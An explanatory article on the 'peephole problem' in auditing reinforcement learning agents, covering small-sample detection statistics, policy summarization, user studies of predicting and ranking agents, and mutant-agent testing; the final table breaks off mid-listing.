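# The peephole problem in auditing reinforcement learning agents

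## What the peephole problem is

The peephole problem is the difficulty of judging an artificial agent from a very small sample of its behaviour. It arises in reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error from numerical rewards. An agent may practise for tens of thousands of rounds and can meet far more situations than anyone could watch, but the person who has to decide whether it works sees only a handful of them.

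The peephole image comes from Jonathan Dodge and Margaret Burnett's *Position* (2020), a short workshop paper on explainable AI, the field that tries to make AI systems' decisions understandable to people. Their example was an experiment from their own group at Oregon State University. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues trained an agent for 30,000 episodes, each a complete game. Each participant then saw the agent make 14 decisions in a two-hour laboratory session, about the normal length for such sessions. Dodge and Burnett described people in this position as "gazing into a vast expanse of behavior through a tiny peephole".

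### The vocabulary, through one small game

Anderson and colleagues built a small war game for their experiment. Each map has four quadrants containing friendly and hostile forts, towns, cities and tanks. The agent must attack one quadrant. It gains points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points when it or its allies take damage. Once it has destroyed something, it moves to a new map with whatever health it has left. The game ends when the agent dies.

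A *state* is the situation at one moment: which objects are where, whose side they are on, and how much health they have. An *action* is something the agent can do in that state, here an attack on one of the four quadrants. A *decision point* is a moment when the agent chooses an action. An *episode* is one complete run of the task, from the first map to the agent's death. The textbook-length overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses "episode" only for tasks that end at some terminal state, after which a new run can begin, and not for tasks that could go on forever.

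The *policy* is the rule, learned in training, by which the agent picks an action in each state. In this game it works through *Q-values*. A Q-value is the agent's own estimate of the total future reward that follows from taking a given action in a given state. At the first decision point of the session the agent attacked the second quadrant and scored 121 points, 21 for damaging the target and 100 for destroying it. The Q-value of that attack has to cover more than those 121 points, because the attack also affects how much health the agent carries to the next map. Rewards that lie further off count for less. With the discount factor of 0.9 that Anderson and colleagues used, the quantity to estimate is

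Q(s, a) = expected value of r₀ + 0.9 r₁ + 0.81 r₂ + …

where s is the state, a the action, and r₀, r₁, r₂ the rewards at this decision point and the ones after it. A hundred points two decisions from now therefore add 81 to the estimate. Once training is over, the agent computes the four Q-values for the state in front of it and takes the action with the highest.

That rule is short, but knowing it isn't enough to predict what the agent will do on a particular map. The Q-values come from neural networks, and the direct way to find out what they yield in a given state is to feed that state in. There are many states to try. Suppose, for simplicity, that each quadrant holds exactly one building, which can be a small fort, a big fort, a town or a city, and can be friendly or hostile. That makes 8 possibilities per quadrant, 8⁴ = 4,096 maps, and 16,384 pairings of a map with an attack, before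 counting the tanks or the health points, which vary continuously. All the situations an agent can meet, combined with all the actions it can take in them, make up its *state-action space*. The designers of this game deliberately kept it tiny. For StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game, Anderson and colleagues cite an estimate of about 10²⁶ possible actions.

### What an audit asks

An *assessor* is anyone who inspects the agent, whether a study participant, an expert in the task, or a professional auditor. The assessor's *exposure* is the set of decisions or episodes they see. From that exposure, the assessor tries to judge how good the agent is, where it fails, and when people can rely on it.

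These are ordinary questions for users too. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) lists what prompts people to seek an explanation of an AI system, including what the system will do next, how to avoid its failure modes, and what to do if it gets something wrong. Some of these questions are harder than others to answer after seeing only a little of an agent's behavior. A few typical games give at least a rough idea of how well an agent usually plays. They are much poorer evidence about failures, which may occur in states that seldom come up. They are poorer still as evidence about reliance, since an assessor can't say where to trust the agent and where not to without having seen some of both.

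### What Dodge and Burnett argued

In their 2020 paper, Dodge and Burnett asked how researchers can tell whether an explanation of an AI system is good, not how to audit the system. One such explanation is a bar chart of expected rewards displayed beside the agent's move. Researchers usually evaluate explanations by running a study with users, and Dodge and Burnett discussed limited exposure as one weakness of that method.

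They built the argument on two terms from Hoffman and colleagues. *Explanation goodness* is how well an explanation meets criteria such as clarity and precision. Researchers can judge this in advance, without anyone using the system, and ideally the judges are not the people who designed it. *Explanation satisfaction* is the degree to which users "feel that they understand" the system, which they judge after doing a task with it.

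Dodge and Burnett broadened the second term, satisfaction, to include studies that measure what users can do, such as predicting the agent's next move, whereas Hoffman and colleagues treated a user's actual understanding as a separate thing to measure. *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems* (Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from Dodge and Burnett's circle, distinguishes the two terms more plainly, with goodness as the analytical approach, in which researchers do the judging, and satisfaction as the empirical one, in which the people who receive the explanations work with them.

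An assessor's sense of having understood an agent is weak evidence of actual understanding. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) had 189 people learn to choose the best age for claiming Social Security, the American state pension. After each practice problem, one group received useful explanations, another received text that sounded explanatory but contained nothing new, and a third received none. People rated the useful and the empty explanations as equally satisfying, but on the test that followed, those who had received the useful ones made significantly smaller errors than those who had received the empty ones. They also earned significantly more bonus money than the group with no explanations, though their errors were not significantly smaller than that group's.

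The exposure argument, though, applies to both meanings of satisfaction. Whether a researcher asks participants how they feel or tests what they can predict, the answer depends on the few decisions the participants saw. Dodge and Burnett added that user studies are also noisy because people differ in experience and interest. Some decisions are so easy that nearly everyone predicts them even without an explanation, and others are so hard that hardly anyone can predict them. A designer also makes too many small choices in building an explanation to run a study on each. Dodge and Burnett concluded that user studies suit one explanation or a few, and that researchers who want to cover more need better methods for judging goodness.

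This was a position paper and should be weighed as one. Dodge and Burnett suggested that limited exposure might explain why participants' predictions had not improved over the session, but they did not test this by showing some people 14 decisions and others 140. Anderson and colleagues had already listed the small number of decision points among the threats to their study's validity. Dodge and Burnett also acknowledged a weakness in their own proposal, which is that researchers comparing two designs for an explanation can often agree on which is worse but have no way to measure by how much.

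The concern about exposure applies to audits as well as explanations, because an assessor who sees 14 explained decisions has still seen only 14 decisions. The concept of goodness transfers less well, because an explanation can be clear and accurate even when the move it explains is terrible. A high mark for the explanation therefore doesn't show whether the agent is any good.

Dodge and Burnett mention two ways to make better use of a small exposure. Someone can handcraft *test cases*, which are states or starts of episodes in which an assessor is shown the agent's behaviour. Or software can pick the states with the highest "criticality", where the choice of action matters most by the agent's own estimates. They give these ideas only a few sentences and put most of their effort into *explanation templates*, the fixed forms from which software generates an individual explanation for each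 input, because a researcher can run a template on thousands of inputs and look at all the results together.

### Other names for the same problem

"Peephole problem" is not a standard term. Dodge and Burnett used "peephole" once, as a figure of speech, and a search for it will miss most of the relevant research.

Much of that research is called policy summarization. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (2019) defines the task as extracting sets of state-action pairs that characterise an agent's behaviour globally. The result is a *policy summary*, a small set of states or clips chosen to convey how the agent behaves overall. This line of work is established enough to have its own section in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), which reviews more than 250 papers. Researchers in this field know the peephole problem well. *From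 Actions to Words* (2025) observes that users can take in only a limited number of demonstrations, and that their interpretation of a policy depends heavily on which ones they see. The second point is more worrying for an audit, because two assessors who see equally few but different demonstrations may form different impressions of the same agent.

Software engineers approach the problem differently, under names such as policy testing and *test-case selection*, which covers any rule for deciding which test cases to use when only a few can be run. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a method for picking a varied set of cases that reveal typical flaws in many different agents. *Test Where Decisions Matter* (2024) ranks states by how much the decision there affects safety and tests the highest-ranked ones. Unlike a summary, which is made for a person to look at,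 a test may need no person if software can recognise a failure. But researchers in both fields can examine only a few cases and have to decide which ones stand in for the rest.

### Training history and final behaviour

An audit examines the behaviour of the final policy. The 30,000 episodes are the agent's training history, so contrasting them with fourteen decisions is vivid but compares two different things. Even an assessor who watched every training game would not have seen much of the final policy's behaviour.

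One reason is that the policy kept changing while those games were being played. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) measured how fast this happens in agents that learn Q-values with neural networks. In a typical Atari run of DQN, a standard algorithm of this kind, the action with the highest Q-value changed in about 10% of states after a single update. The researchers asked more than 50 specialists, including three of DQN's inventors, how many updates a change of that size would take, and the median guess was 1,000. Over a training run of ten million updates, the preferred action in an average state changes about a million times. Even after scores had levelled off, it still changed in about 5% of states at each update. These figures come from Atari agents and may not hold for the four-quadrant game, but they show that a training log can record the choices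 of a very long series of policies, of which only the last is put into use.

During training, the agent also makes some moves at random, so that it tries things it would otherwise never try. In the four-quadrant game, Anderson and colleagues started with 90% of choices being random and lowered the share to 10%. Some of those random moves were attacks on the agent's own allies. The random moves stopped after training, and the finished agent appeared never to attack an ally unless it had no other option. Anyone who judged the agent by its training games would have found a fault that it no longer showed.

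The learning algorithm had estimated the value of each action on the assumption that random moves would continue, so the finished agent's Q-values still included heavy penalties for harming allies, often even when the action was an attack on an enemy. Anderson and colleagues called this "paranoia" and regarded it as a kind of bug. Training records can thus help explain an oddity in the final policy, even though they are a poor guide to what it does.

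The log also omits states that no training game reached. The neural network still returns Q-values for these states, and the agent will act on them. Engineers use the term *distribution shift* when the situations an agent meets in use differ from those in training or testing. An audit therefore has to cover states that do not appear in the 30,000 episodes.

Separate training runs of the same algorithm on the same task can end with similar scores but produce policies that behave differently and fail in different ways (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, 2026, *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*). An audit therefore applies only to the policy the assessor examined, and a retrained copy needs a new audit.

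*DreamTest* (2026) uses the training log as data for a model that predicts where an agent is likely to fail, and the predictions help decide which situations to test on the agent itself. A simulated agent can play as many more games as needed, but an assessor's attention is limited and is better spent on the finished policy than on recordings of earlier versions.

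## How much a few episodes can reveal

Even in a very simple game, an assessor can't check every situation. In *How Do People Rank Multiple Mutant Agents?*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2022) asked people to compare agents that play an enlarged version of noughts and crosses. The board has 9 by 4 squares, and the first player to get four in a row wins. Each of the 36 squares is empty or holds an X or an O, so there are at most 3³⁶ (about 1.5 × 10¹⁷) arrangements. Many of these can't arise in play. Because the players take turns, there are always either as many Xs as Os or one more, which rules out about five-sixths of the arrangements. The game also stops at the first line of four, which rules out more.

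On the order of 10¹⁶ positions remain. At one position a second, an assessor would need over 300 million years to look at them all. The board allows at most 36 moves per game, so the agent's 125,000 training games covered at most 4.5 million positions, less than a millionth of the total.

A random sample of episodes is more likely to reveal a problem the more often that problem turns up in the episodes the agent plays. The space is too large to check completely, but its size doesn't directly affect what the sample can reveal.

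### The chance of seeing a fault

A *failure* is a visibly bad decision, such as leaving an opponent's three in a row unblocked. A *fault* is the flawed reasoning that causes it, for instance a neural network that undervalues threats along the diagonal. Suppose a fault causes a failure in a share p of episodes. An assessor watches n episodes, chosen at random and independently of one another, and recognises every failure. Each episode is free of the failure with probability 1 − p, and all n of them are free of it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. So

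chance of seeing at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a behavior occurs in 1% of episodes, the chance of seeing it at least once in 14 episodes is 13%. Raising that chance to 95% takes 299 episodes, because (0.99)ⁿ, the chance of missing the behavior in all n episodes, has to fall to 0.05. If a whole episode took only as long as a single decision did in Anderson and colleagues' study, 299 episodes would take about 43 hours.

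| Share of episodes with the failure | Chance of seeing it in 14 episodes | Episodes for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96% | 14 |
| 10% | 77% | 29 |
| 5% | 51% | 59 |
| 1% | 13% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1.4% | 2,995 |

Fourteen episodes are therefore a reasonable test for gross faults but a poor one for anything rarer than about one episode in twenty. Serious failures can be far rarer. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained agents to keep a simulated humanoid body standing, using somewhat under 300,000 episodes for each agent. After training, the median agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes. An assessor watching 14 random episodes of that agent would have roughly one chance in 8,000 of seeing a fall. A 95% chance would take about 330,000 episodes, which is more than the agent was trained on.

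### After a clean sample

Often the assessor sees no failures and has to decide how reassuring that is. The usual approach is to rule out the failure rates that would make such a record very unlikely. With the conventional threshold of 5%, the highest failure rate p that can't be ruled out after 14 episodes is given by (1 − p)¹⁴ = 0.05, which makes p about 19%. An agent that fails in nearly one episode out of five would still get through 14 episodes without a failure about one time in twenty.

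Statisticians have a shortcut for this calculation called the *rule of three*. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, and when p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. The equation therefore reduces to np ≈ 3, so the upper limit is about 3/n. For 14 episodes the rule gives 21%, which is a little too high. For 30 it gives 10%, against an exact figure of 9.5%, and for 300 both figures are about 1%.

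The rule is best known in medicine, where people are also tempted to read "no complications so far" as "safe". *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons and takes it from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, "If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?" In drug safety, *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use as a regulatory requirement and notes that it also works for subgroups of patients.

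An assessor who wants to know where people can rely on an agent has to look at subgroups of episodes, and a small sample leaves few episodes in each. Suppose the agent in the four-quadrant war game began only 4 of the 14 episodes in a weak position. Even if all 4 went well, the exact upper limit on the failure rate from weak positions would be 53%.

The 95% is how often the method gives a limit that holds, not the probability that this particular agent's fault rate is below 19%. To get that probability, an assessor has to add a *prior*, a statement of how likely the various fault rates seemed before the test. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that priors meant to express ignorance can produce conflicting estimates when a sample contains no events. After these 14 clean episodes, a prior that treats all fault rates as equally likely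 gives an expected rate of 6.3%, while another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives 3.3%. Winkler and colleagues recommend using whatever real information is available. For an agent, that might be the record of earlier versions on the same task, though retraining can make that record a weak guide.

### Kinds of behaviour not yet seen

The detection formula deals with one fault at a time. An assessor may also want to know how much of the agent's behaviour is still unseen, without having any particular fault in mind. The *Good-Turing estimate*, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and which goes back to Alan Turing's wartime codebreaking, answers this from the sample alone. The assessor sorts the episodes into kinds of behaviour, counts the kinds that occurred exactly once, and divides by the number of episodes:

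chance that the next episode shows a new kind ≈ f₁ / n,

where f₁ is the number of kinds seen once. If 6 of 14 episodes each show a kind of behaviour that no other episode shows, the estimate is 6/14, or about 43%.

A sample can carry information about what is missing from it. Pananjady, Muthukumar and Thangaraj (2024), in *Just Wing It*, explain the estimate by setting aside each episode in turn and treating it as the next one to arrive. The episode counts as new if none of the other 13 shows the same kind of behaviour. The share of episodes that count as new is f₁/n.

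*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied the estimate to automated software testing, in which one program feeds millions of generated inputs to another. In one example, 12 hours of testing an image-processing library had produced 63.6 million inputs, and 447 paths through the code had each been taken by only one input. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was about 7 in a million, and after another 12 hours it was below one in a million. If no error has appeared by then, the estimated chance that the next input exposes one is no higher than this, because an error would itself be new behaviour.

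Fourteen episodes give a much rougher answer. Böhme cites a proof that the estimate's mean squared error is below 1/n. For n = 14, that allows a typical error of up to 27 percentage points, which is large for an estimate of 43%. Better formulas help only a little. In *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, Lee and Böhme (2024) used an algorithm to search for alternatives and reduced the mean squared error to roughly 80% of Good-Turing's, which would turn 27 points into 24. The improvement was most dependable when there were at least as many observations as kinds, and 14 episodes of a complicated agent may well be too few for that.

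The estimate also depends on how the assessor sorts the episodes. If they treat every game as unique, all 14 kinds occur once and the estimate is 100%. If they distinguish only wins from losses, and have seen at least two of each, it is zero. Both figures are correct for their categories, but the estimate is of little use unless the categories matter for the audit. New behaviour may also be harmless. *NOVA* (2026), which applies the estimate to what AI systems generate, similarly points out that the unseen share includes invalid outputs, so it gives only an upper limit on the valid ones still to be found.

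### What selection gains and what it costs

An assessor who can review only 14 episodes might do better to choose them by a rule than at random, as assumed so far. Suppose 5% of the episodes an agent meets have a difficult start, and the agent fails in 20% of those and never fails elsewhere. Its overall failure rate is 1%. If the assessor uses a rule that selects only difficult starts, the chance of seeing at least one failure in 14 episodes is 1 − 0.8¹⁴, or 96%, compared with 13% for 14 random episodes. The assessor would need 311 random episodes to match that 96% chance.

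A sample chosen this way no longer shows how common the failure is. The assessor will see about three failures in 14 cases and might conclude that the agent fails in a fifth of all episodes, which is twenty times the true rate. Uesato and colleagues use a standard correction called importance sampling. It weights each failure by the probability of its start in ordinary episodes, divided by the probability that the rule would pick that start. In the example, the rule picks each difficult start twenty times as often as ordinary play would produce it, so each failure counts as one-twentieth. Three failures in 14 cases then give 3/14 × 1/20, or 1.1%, which is close to the true rate.

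This correction works only if the assessor knows the selection probabilities, and it can still need a large sample. Uesato and colleagues trained a program to predict which starting poses would make the humanoid fall, and used it to choose test cases. They needed a median of 33 episodes to find a fall, while random testing needed 110,000. Estimating how often falls happen, to within a factor of three and with 95% confidence, took 15,000 episodes, compared with 510,000 for random testing. One failure is enough to show that a fault exists, so selection helped far more with finding a fall than with the estimate, which has to reflect all the circumstances in which the agent fails, in the right proportions.

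The selection rule may also never pick the faulty starts, and no correction can remove that risk. In that case p is zero among the cases shown, and the detection formula gives zero for any n. Uesato and colleagues saw something similar with a simple rule that reran the starts on which an agent had failed during training. The rule found no failures for one humanoid agent, which had learned to cope with all of those starts but still fell from others.

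They suggest running random tests alongside selected ones, which at worst doubles the testing required. An assessor with 14 cases could split them evenly. In the example above, 7 difficult starts and 7 random ones would give about an 80% chance of seeing the failure, compared with 96% for 14 difficult starts. The random half offers some protection against a bad rule for selecting tests, but not much, because the fault rate could still be as high as 35% after seven clean random episodes.

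### Where the formulas break down

These calculations assume independent observations, but decisions within one episode are not independent. In the four-quadrant game, a bad early decision can leave the agent with less health for later ones. In an extreme case, a fault would spoil every decision in 1% of episodes and none in the rest. Fourteen decisions from two episodes would then amount to two observations. The chance of seeing the fault would be 2% instead of 13%, and if no fault appeared, the fault rate could still be as high as 78%, instead of 19%. Real cases will usually fall between this extreme and full independence, but an assessor who counts each decision as a separate episode will be overconfident.

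Correlation can make the Good-Turing estimate badly wrong. Pananjady and colleagues describe a process that usually stays in its current state and occasionally jumps to one picked at random from a very large set. If it jumps at one step in ten, the estimate averages at most 10%, even when more than three-quarters of the states are still unseen. A state that appears several times in a row no longer counts as seen once, so the sample looks more complete than it is. They instead compare each observation only with those far enough away in the sequence to be nearly independent of it. This works when the sequence is much longer than the stretch over which neighbouring states resemble each other, but fourteen decisions will seldom be enough.

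The formulas also assume that there is no distribution shift, which can change the fault rate even when the policy stays the same. If difficult starts make up 5% of test episodes but half of those in use, the fault rate in the earlier example rises from 1% to 10%. Böhme's estimates are similarly limited to inputs that the testing program can generate. His method also assumes that inputs are chosen in roughly the same way throughout. Assessors often have good reasons to follow up whatever looked suspicious in the last episode, but doing so breaks that assumption.

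The assessor may also miss a failure or mistake it for a clever move. If they recognise each failure with probability r, the chance of detection falls to 1 − (1 − pr)ⁿ. For a 1% fault and 14 episodes, an assessor who notices half of all failures has a 7% chance of detecting it instead of 13%. A clean record is also weaker evidence, because the 19% limit now applies only to failures they would have noticed, and the limit on all failures is about 39%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells medical reviewers to ask of any study reporting zero events how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, how many patients they followed and for how long. More episodes can make up for an assessor who sometimes misses a failure, but not for one who doesn't know how to recognise that kind of failure, because then r is zero.

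### Average reward as an alternative

Researchers commonly evaluate reinforcement learning agents by their average reward, which a computer can calculate by running the agent thousands of times. Given the difficulties described above, a reader might reasonably ask why anyone should watch episodes.

Averaging reward over a sample of episodes measures overall performance more precisely than an assessor could by watching. If the total reward in an episode always lies between 0 and 1, about 3,750 independent episodes are enough for 95% confidence that the true average is no more than 0.02 below the measured one. This follows from a standard inequality that Uesato and colleagues discuss.

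The guarantee weakens when a rare event carries a very large penalty, because the number of episodes required grows with the square of the range of possible rewards. If one crash can lose a thousand times as much reward as an ordinary episode can gain, the same precision takes a million times as many episodes. With fewer episodes, the sample may contain no crash, and the average will then look excellent.

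Even a perfectly accurate average reward doesn't locate a fault. An agent that loses a point in every episode has the same average as one that plays perfectly 99 times and loses 100 points in the hundredth episode. An auditor would want to know which agent they had and, in the second case, what was special about the hundredth episode. Average reward can also be a poor guide to which version of an agent is safest. It usually rises fairly steadily during training, but when Uesato and colleagues measured the failure rates of 50 humanoid agents saved at different stages, the rates went up and down. After 500,000 random test episodes, 36 of the 50 agents had never failed, so counting failures gave no basis for choosing among them.

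The average also includes only what the designers put into the reward. If the designers of the four-quadrant game had left out the penalty for harming allies, an agent that regularly destroyed friendly towns could still have earned a high average. *Beyond Value*, by Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues, lists related ways a good average can mislead: an agent may exploit quirks of the simulator, pick up strange habits unrelated to the task, or earn a reward that doesn't match success in actual use. Running more episodes in the same simulator with the same reward corrects none of these problems.

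Automatic runs can record more than reward, though. A program can count any failure it can recognise, such as a fall, and by the rule of three, 3,000 independent runs without a failure lower the 95% upper limit on the failure rate to 0.1%. For such failures, in a simulator close enough to real use, a person watching 14 episodes adds very little. Human inspection is mainly useful for finding failures that nobody has written a check for, and for working out what caused the failures a program has found.

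## What people learn about an agent in one session

The detection formulas represent an assessor by one number, the probability of recognising a failure. Real assessors also form theories about why the agent acts as it does, forget some of what they saw, and guess at situations they never saw. Two experiments recorded what people concluded about an agent in about two hours. In one, the 14-decision study behind Dodge and Burnett's peephole image, participants predicted what the agent would do. In the other, participants ranked six agents from best to worst.

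### Predicting 14 decisions

For the prediction study, Anderson and colleagues recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science students and anyone who had taken a course in AI. About half were engineering students, and 97 had played at least ten hours of real-time strategy games, the genre that the four-quadrant war game imitates. After a 20-minute tutorial, everyone worked through the same 14 decision points in the same order, with up to 12 minutes for the first and 8 for each of the rest. At each one, participants looked at the map, clicked on the object they expected the agent to attack, and wrote down why. They saw what the agent did only after answering.

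The agent died four times, so the 14 decisions came from just four games. The researchers wanted every type of object to appear at least once, along with some maps that differed only in details such as health, so they did not choose the decisions at random.

The participants fell into four groups of about 30. The control group saw only the agent's moves and the score. A second group also saw *saliency maps*, which highlight the parts of a situation that most affect the agent's estimates. To make one, software alters one object at a time, for instance by turning an enemy into a friend or changing its health by 30%, and recalculates the Q-value. The more the Q-value changes, the brighter the object appears. A third group saw *reward bars*, which split each Q-value into the kinds of points the agent expects to gain or lose. The agent estimated six kinds separately, such as points for destroying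 enemy forts and penalties for damage to friendly ones, and added them up:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Q₆(s, a).

With four possible attacks, that made 24 bars per decision. The last group saw both the maps and the bars.

At the end, participants described in writing how the agent worked. *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) gives the marking scheme. An answer earned 25 points for each of four ideas: the agent acts consistently, it tries to maximise its score, it attacks enemies rather than friends, and it prefers large, healthy targets. Finer observations raised the mark slightly, and misconceptions lowered it slightly.

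People who saw both kinds of explanation scored significantly higher than the control group. The published statistics imply a gap of about 23 points, while scores within each group typically varied by about 31. The reward bars seem to have contributed more than the maps. Participants who saw the bars did significantly better than those who didn't, but the advantage for those who saw the maps was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.086).

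These marks probably overstate what people learned by watching, because anyone who understood the rules in the tutorial could guess that the agent pursues points and prefers to attack enemies. A better test is whether people noticed something odd about this particular agent. Only eight participants described its "paranoia" about harming allies. All eight had reward bars, which showed the flaw as large negative bars, but so did more than 50 people who didn't mention it. Fifteen participants noticed that the agent behaved differently when close to death, and ten of them had saliency maps.

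### Why the predictions did not improve

The predictions varied far more from one decision to the next than from one group to another. At decision 5 there was only one enemy on the map, and nearly everyone expected the agent to attack it. At decisions 2, 3 and 13, at least three-quarters of the control group were right without any explanation. At decisions 10 and 12, the agent attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar ones, and no group did better than the 25% expected from guessing. Nobody who had only the reward bars got decision 10 right.

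Anderson and colleagues found no sign that any group improved over the session. Dodge and Burnett suggested limited exposure as the explanation, which is plausible, but the design can't separate it from several others. Because everyone saw the decisions in the same order, a hard decision late in the session could hide what people had learned. Detecting a modest improvement would require varying the order of the games between participants, or placing equally hard decisions early and late.

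The decisions involving enemy tanks come close to such a comparison. At decision 3, a tank was the only enemy, and the agent attacked it. At decision 4, a tank was threatening a friendly city, and the agent ignored it and attacked a different enemy. Anderson and colleagues report that 77% of participants got decision 4 wrong, but they also say that only 19 people got it right, which would mean 85% got it wrong. A similar situation came up at decision 7. By then everyone had seen the agent attack a tank when there was no other target and ignore one when there was another target, but no group did better than guessing.

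The agent attacked tanks only when it had no other enemy to attack, probably because none of its six reward categories covers tanks. The participants saw two examples of this, which were enough to suggest the rule, but most of them didn't use them. More exposure might have helped, since a third or fourth example is more convincing than a second.

Some participants had too much to read. Those with both kinds of explanation ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. They also made the worst predictions at decisions 6, 9 and 11, where the control group made the best. At decision 6, a control participant correctly expected the agent to attack the enemy with the least health. A participant with both maps and bars tried to combine the agent's own health, the friend-or-enemy map and a supposed preference for healthier enemies, and chose the wrong quadrant.

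Explanations also drew attention away from the game. Anderson and colleagues found that people shown only reward bars referred to the current map significantly less than the other groups when giving reasons for their predictions. Many of them tried to imagine the next bar chart and worked back from it to the move. This helped with the tanks but had no clear benefit overall.

People can evidently get better at describing an agent without getting better at predicting it. Koujalgi and colleagues reanalysed the 14-decision data, giving partial credit for near misses, and still found no significant difference in prediction between the four groups. This is awkward for an audit, because someone who can fluently explain how an agent works may not be able to predict what it will do next.

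### Reading human motives into an agent

Many of the wrong predictions about tanks would have been good advice for a human commander. One participant wrote that "before attacking you need to save your territory first". The agent had no such principle, but someone who has seen only a few of its decisions has to guess at the rest, and the obvious guess is that it will do what a sensible person would do.

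Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) studied this habit in *Can You See How I Learn?* by asking people to interpret clips of agents in training. They first interviewed nine people about an agent learning to cross a frozen lake without falling through holes. They then gave a questionnaire to 34 people, who watched a simulated cleaning robot and a robot arm that pushed a box of medicine across a table. The cleaning robot trained for 10,000 episodes, and the researchers saved a copy of it every 500. A 94-second video, cut into three clips, showed these copies in action.

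The observers judged overall progress fairly well. Their estimates of how much each robot had learned rose over the three clips, and they correctly saw that the cleaning robot improved faster at first and the arm faster later. They were less reliable about the reasons for the behaviour. One interviewee thought the agent on the lake was trying to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although its reward did not include safety. Observers of the medicine robot thought it wanted to place the box safely for the patient. In 816 written answers, Hilpert and colleagues found only eight cases of someone attributing a machine-learning mechanism to the robot.

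The questions encouraged some of this. The interviewers asked what was going on in the agent's "brain", and the questionnaire included a question about the robot's goals, which assumes that it had some. Hilpert and colleagues acknowledge the problem with the interviews, and they replaced the human-like figure on the lake with a robot for the second study. Even so, an assessor who believes that an agent is trying to be safe will expect it to be cautious in situations they haven't seen, even though its training may not have made it cautious there.

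How researchers present the footage also seems to matter. In the interviews, people who watched the training in short clips made about three times as many observations as people who watched it in one piece. With only nine participants, this is weak evidence, but splitting a recording into clips is easy.

### Six agents, five of them damaged

An auditor often has to choose between several versions of an agent, and Dodge and colleagues studied this task. They gave ten people, aged 20 to 68, two hours to rank six agents that played the 9-by-4 noughts-and-crosses game. The participants chose which two agents would play each other and stepped through the game while thinking aloud. Charts showed how one of the agents scored each of the 36 squares. After each game, the participants completed a structured review and rated both agents.

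To check whether a ranking was right, the researchers needed agents whose quality they could control. They made damaged copies of one trained agent and called them *mutant agents*. In each copy, they added random noise to all the weights, the numbers set by training, in one layer of the neural network. The noise followed a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of 0.01, 0.1, 1 or 10. Six layers and four noise levels gave 24 copies, from which they chose five that covered a wide range of ability.

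The idea comes from *mutation testing* in software engineering. Programmers plant small errors in working code, such as a minus sign in place of a plus, and count how many their tests catch. Here the planted errors test the assessor together with the assessor's charts and tools. The method works on almost any neural network and needs no new training. Dodge and colleagues admit that random noise may not resemble the systematic faults that agents acquire in training, so people who can spot a mutant might still miss a real fault.

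For the true order, the researchers ran a tournament in which every pair of agents played 1,000 games.

| True rank | Noise added | Tournament wins out of 5,000 | Wins against a random player | Participants who placed it correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 4,470 | 98% | 7 of 10 |
| 2 | 0.1, layer 2 | 3,811 | 94% | 5 of 10 |
| 3 | 0.1, layer 3 | 2,712 | 93% | 3 of 10 |
| 4 | 1, layer 5 | 2,017 | 73% | 3 of 10 |
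| 5 | 1, layer 4 | 1,474 | 81% | 4 of 10 |
| 6 | 1, layer 1 | 503 | 48% | 7 of 10 |

Even this order depends on the test used. The fifth agent won more often than the fourth against a player that moves at random, so ranking the agents by those games would have swapped the two.

Participants evidently learned a good deal about the agents in two hours. On average, they placed 2.9 of the six agents correctly, compared with an average of one for a random ordering. Of their 31 misplacements, 23 were off by only one position. Two participants got the whole order right, which a random guess has a 1 in 720 chance of doing.

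### Telling similar agents apart

Nearly everyone struggled to rank the agents in the middle of the table. Dodge and colleagues describe this with the term *explanation resolution*, borrowed from microscopy, where resolution is the smallest distance at which two points still look separate. An explanation has high resolution if it lets people tell apart agents that differ only slightly. Researchers can measure it by how much the rankings people make with the explanation differ from the true order.

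The tournament results show why an assessor might need explanations. The lower-ranked agent won 16% of all the games. When two agents are far apart, a few more games make such an upset much less likely to decide the result. The third agent beat the first in 16% of their games, but would win a best-of-five match only about 3% of the time. The fourth agent beat the third in 47% of their games, and a best-of-five match lowers that only to 45%. Those two would have to play about 1,000 games for the better one to have a 95% chance of coming out ahead. Nobody can watch that many in a session, so an assessor has to learn which agent is better from explanations or from other match-ups.

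One of the two participants with a perfect ranking used the charts to put the third agent above the fourth, because the third agent's scoring of the possible moves made more sense to them. That is a single case, though, and the study had no group without charts, so it can't show how much the charts helped in general.

Comparing two agents through a common opponent can help or mislead. The third agent beat the fifth in 91% of games, while the fourth beat the fifth in only 59%. If an assessor watches each of them play the fifth agent a dozen times, the third will win more games about 95% of the time. That takes 24 games instead of 1,000. Against the sixth and weakest agent, however, the third won only 78% of its games and the fourth won 86%, so an assessor who used that opponent would probably rank the two in the wrong order. The participants could not have known in advance which opponent would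 be informative.

Dodge and colleagues observed four approaches to choosing match-ups, though two of the ten participants did not clearly follow any of them. The scores in the table come from the study's results for individual participants.

| Approach | Agents placed correctly, by participant |
|---|---|
| Run a game for every agent against the same opponent and advance them all together | 2 |
| Give every agent about the same number of games | 2, 2, 2 |
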